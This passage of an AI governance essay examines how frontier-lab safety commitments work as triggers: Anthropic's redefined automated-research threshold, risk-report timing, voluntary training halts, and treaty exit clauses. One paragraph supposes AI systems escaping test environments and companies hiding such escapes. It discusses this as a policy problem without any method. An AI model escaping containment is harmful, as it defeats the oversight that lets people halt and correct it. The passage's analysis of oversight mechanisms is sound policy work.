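Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard that is. Under the February version of its policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. By then, the company's models had done so well on most of its tests of independent work that the tests could no longer establish whether a model had crossed the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 was close to it. In its review of the same risk report, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic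 had not adequately supported its finding that the risk was very low.

Anthropic then changed the definition in the July revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It adds that a model would not meet the threshold if overall AI progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. In a securities filing of 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Anthropic based this on the progress it expected, not on what it had observed its current models do.

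Declaring a threshold early is better than declaring it late. But under the policy's commitments about competitors, Anthropic has to delay after crossing the threshold only if it also has a clear lead or if all its close competitors are careful. This trigger therefore combines the weaknesses of both kinds of promise. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz also expects that if a model crosses a company's threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He doesn't think the thresholds are useless, because he expects companies to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed the threshold even when it technically had not.

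A trigger also has to work quickly. In Gan's baseline, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software work to surpassing human scientists. Half of the increase in ability and three quarters of the risk come in the last three months. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, so if it relied on those reports alone, that whole period could fall between two of them.

Events that outsiders can see are harder to redefine. Axios reported in July that, according to Sam Altman, the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. In September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra when its researchers raised safety concerns. The company made both decisions itself and could reverse them at any time. A law could make such halts mandatory, for example by requiring one after any escape from a test environment until an outside body had approved the repairs.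 Companies would then have a stronger motive to hide escapes, so enforcing the law would require inspectors and protection for whistleblowers. The law also wouldn't help if a system caused a catastrophe the first time it escaped.

Finally, a commitment needs terms for ending it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the 1991 START nuclear treaty as perhaps the closest precedent. It ran for 15 years, and either side could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. Six months is a short time in a contest over missiles, but in Gan's model a follower could catch up in less time than that after two years of pausing. A similar clause in an AI agreement would protect the other side only if the country giving notice stayed paused, with inspectors still in its data centres, until the six months ended.
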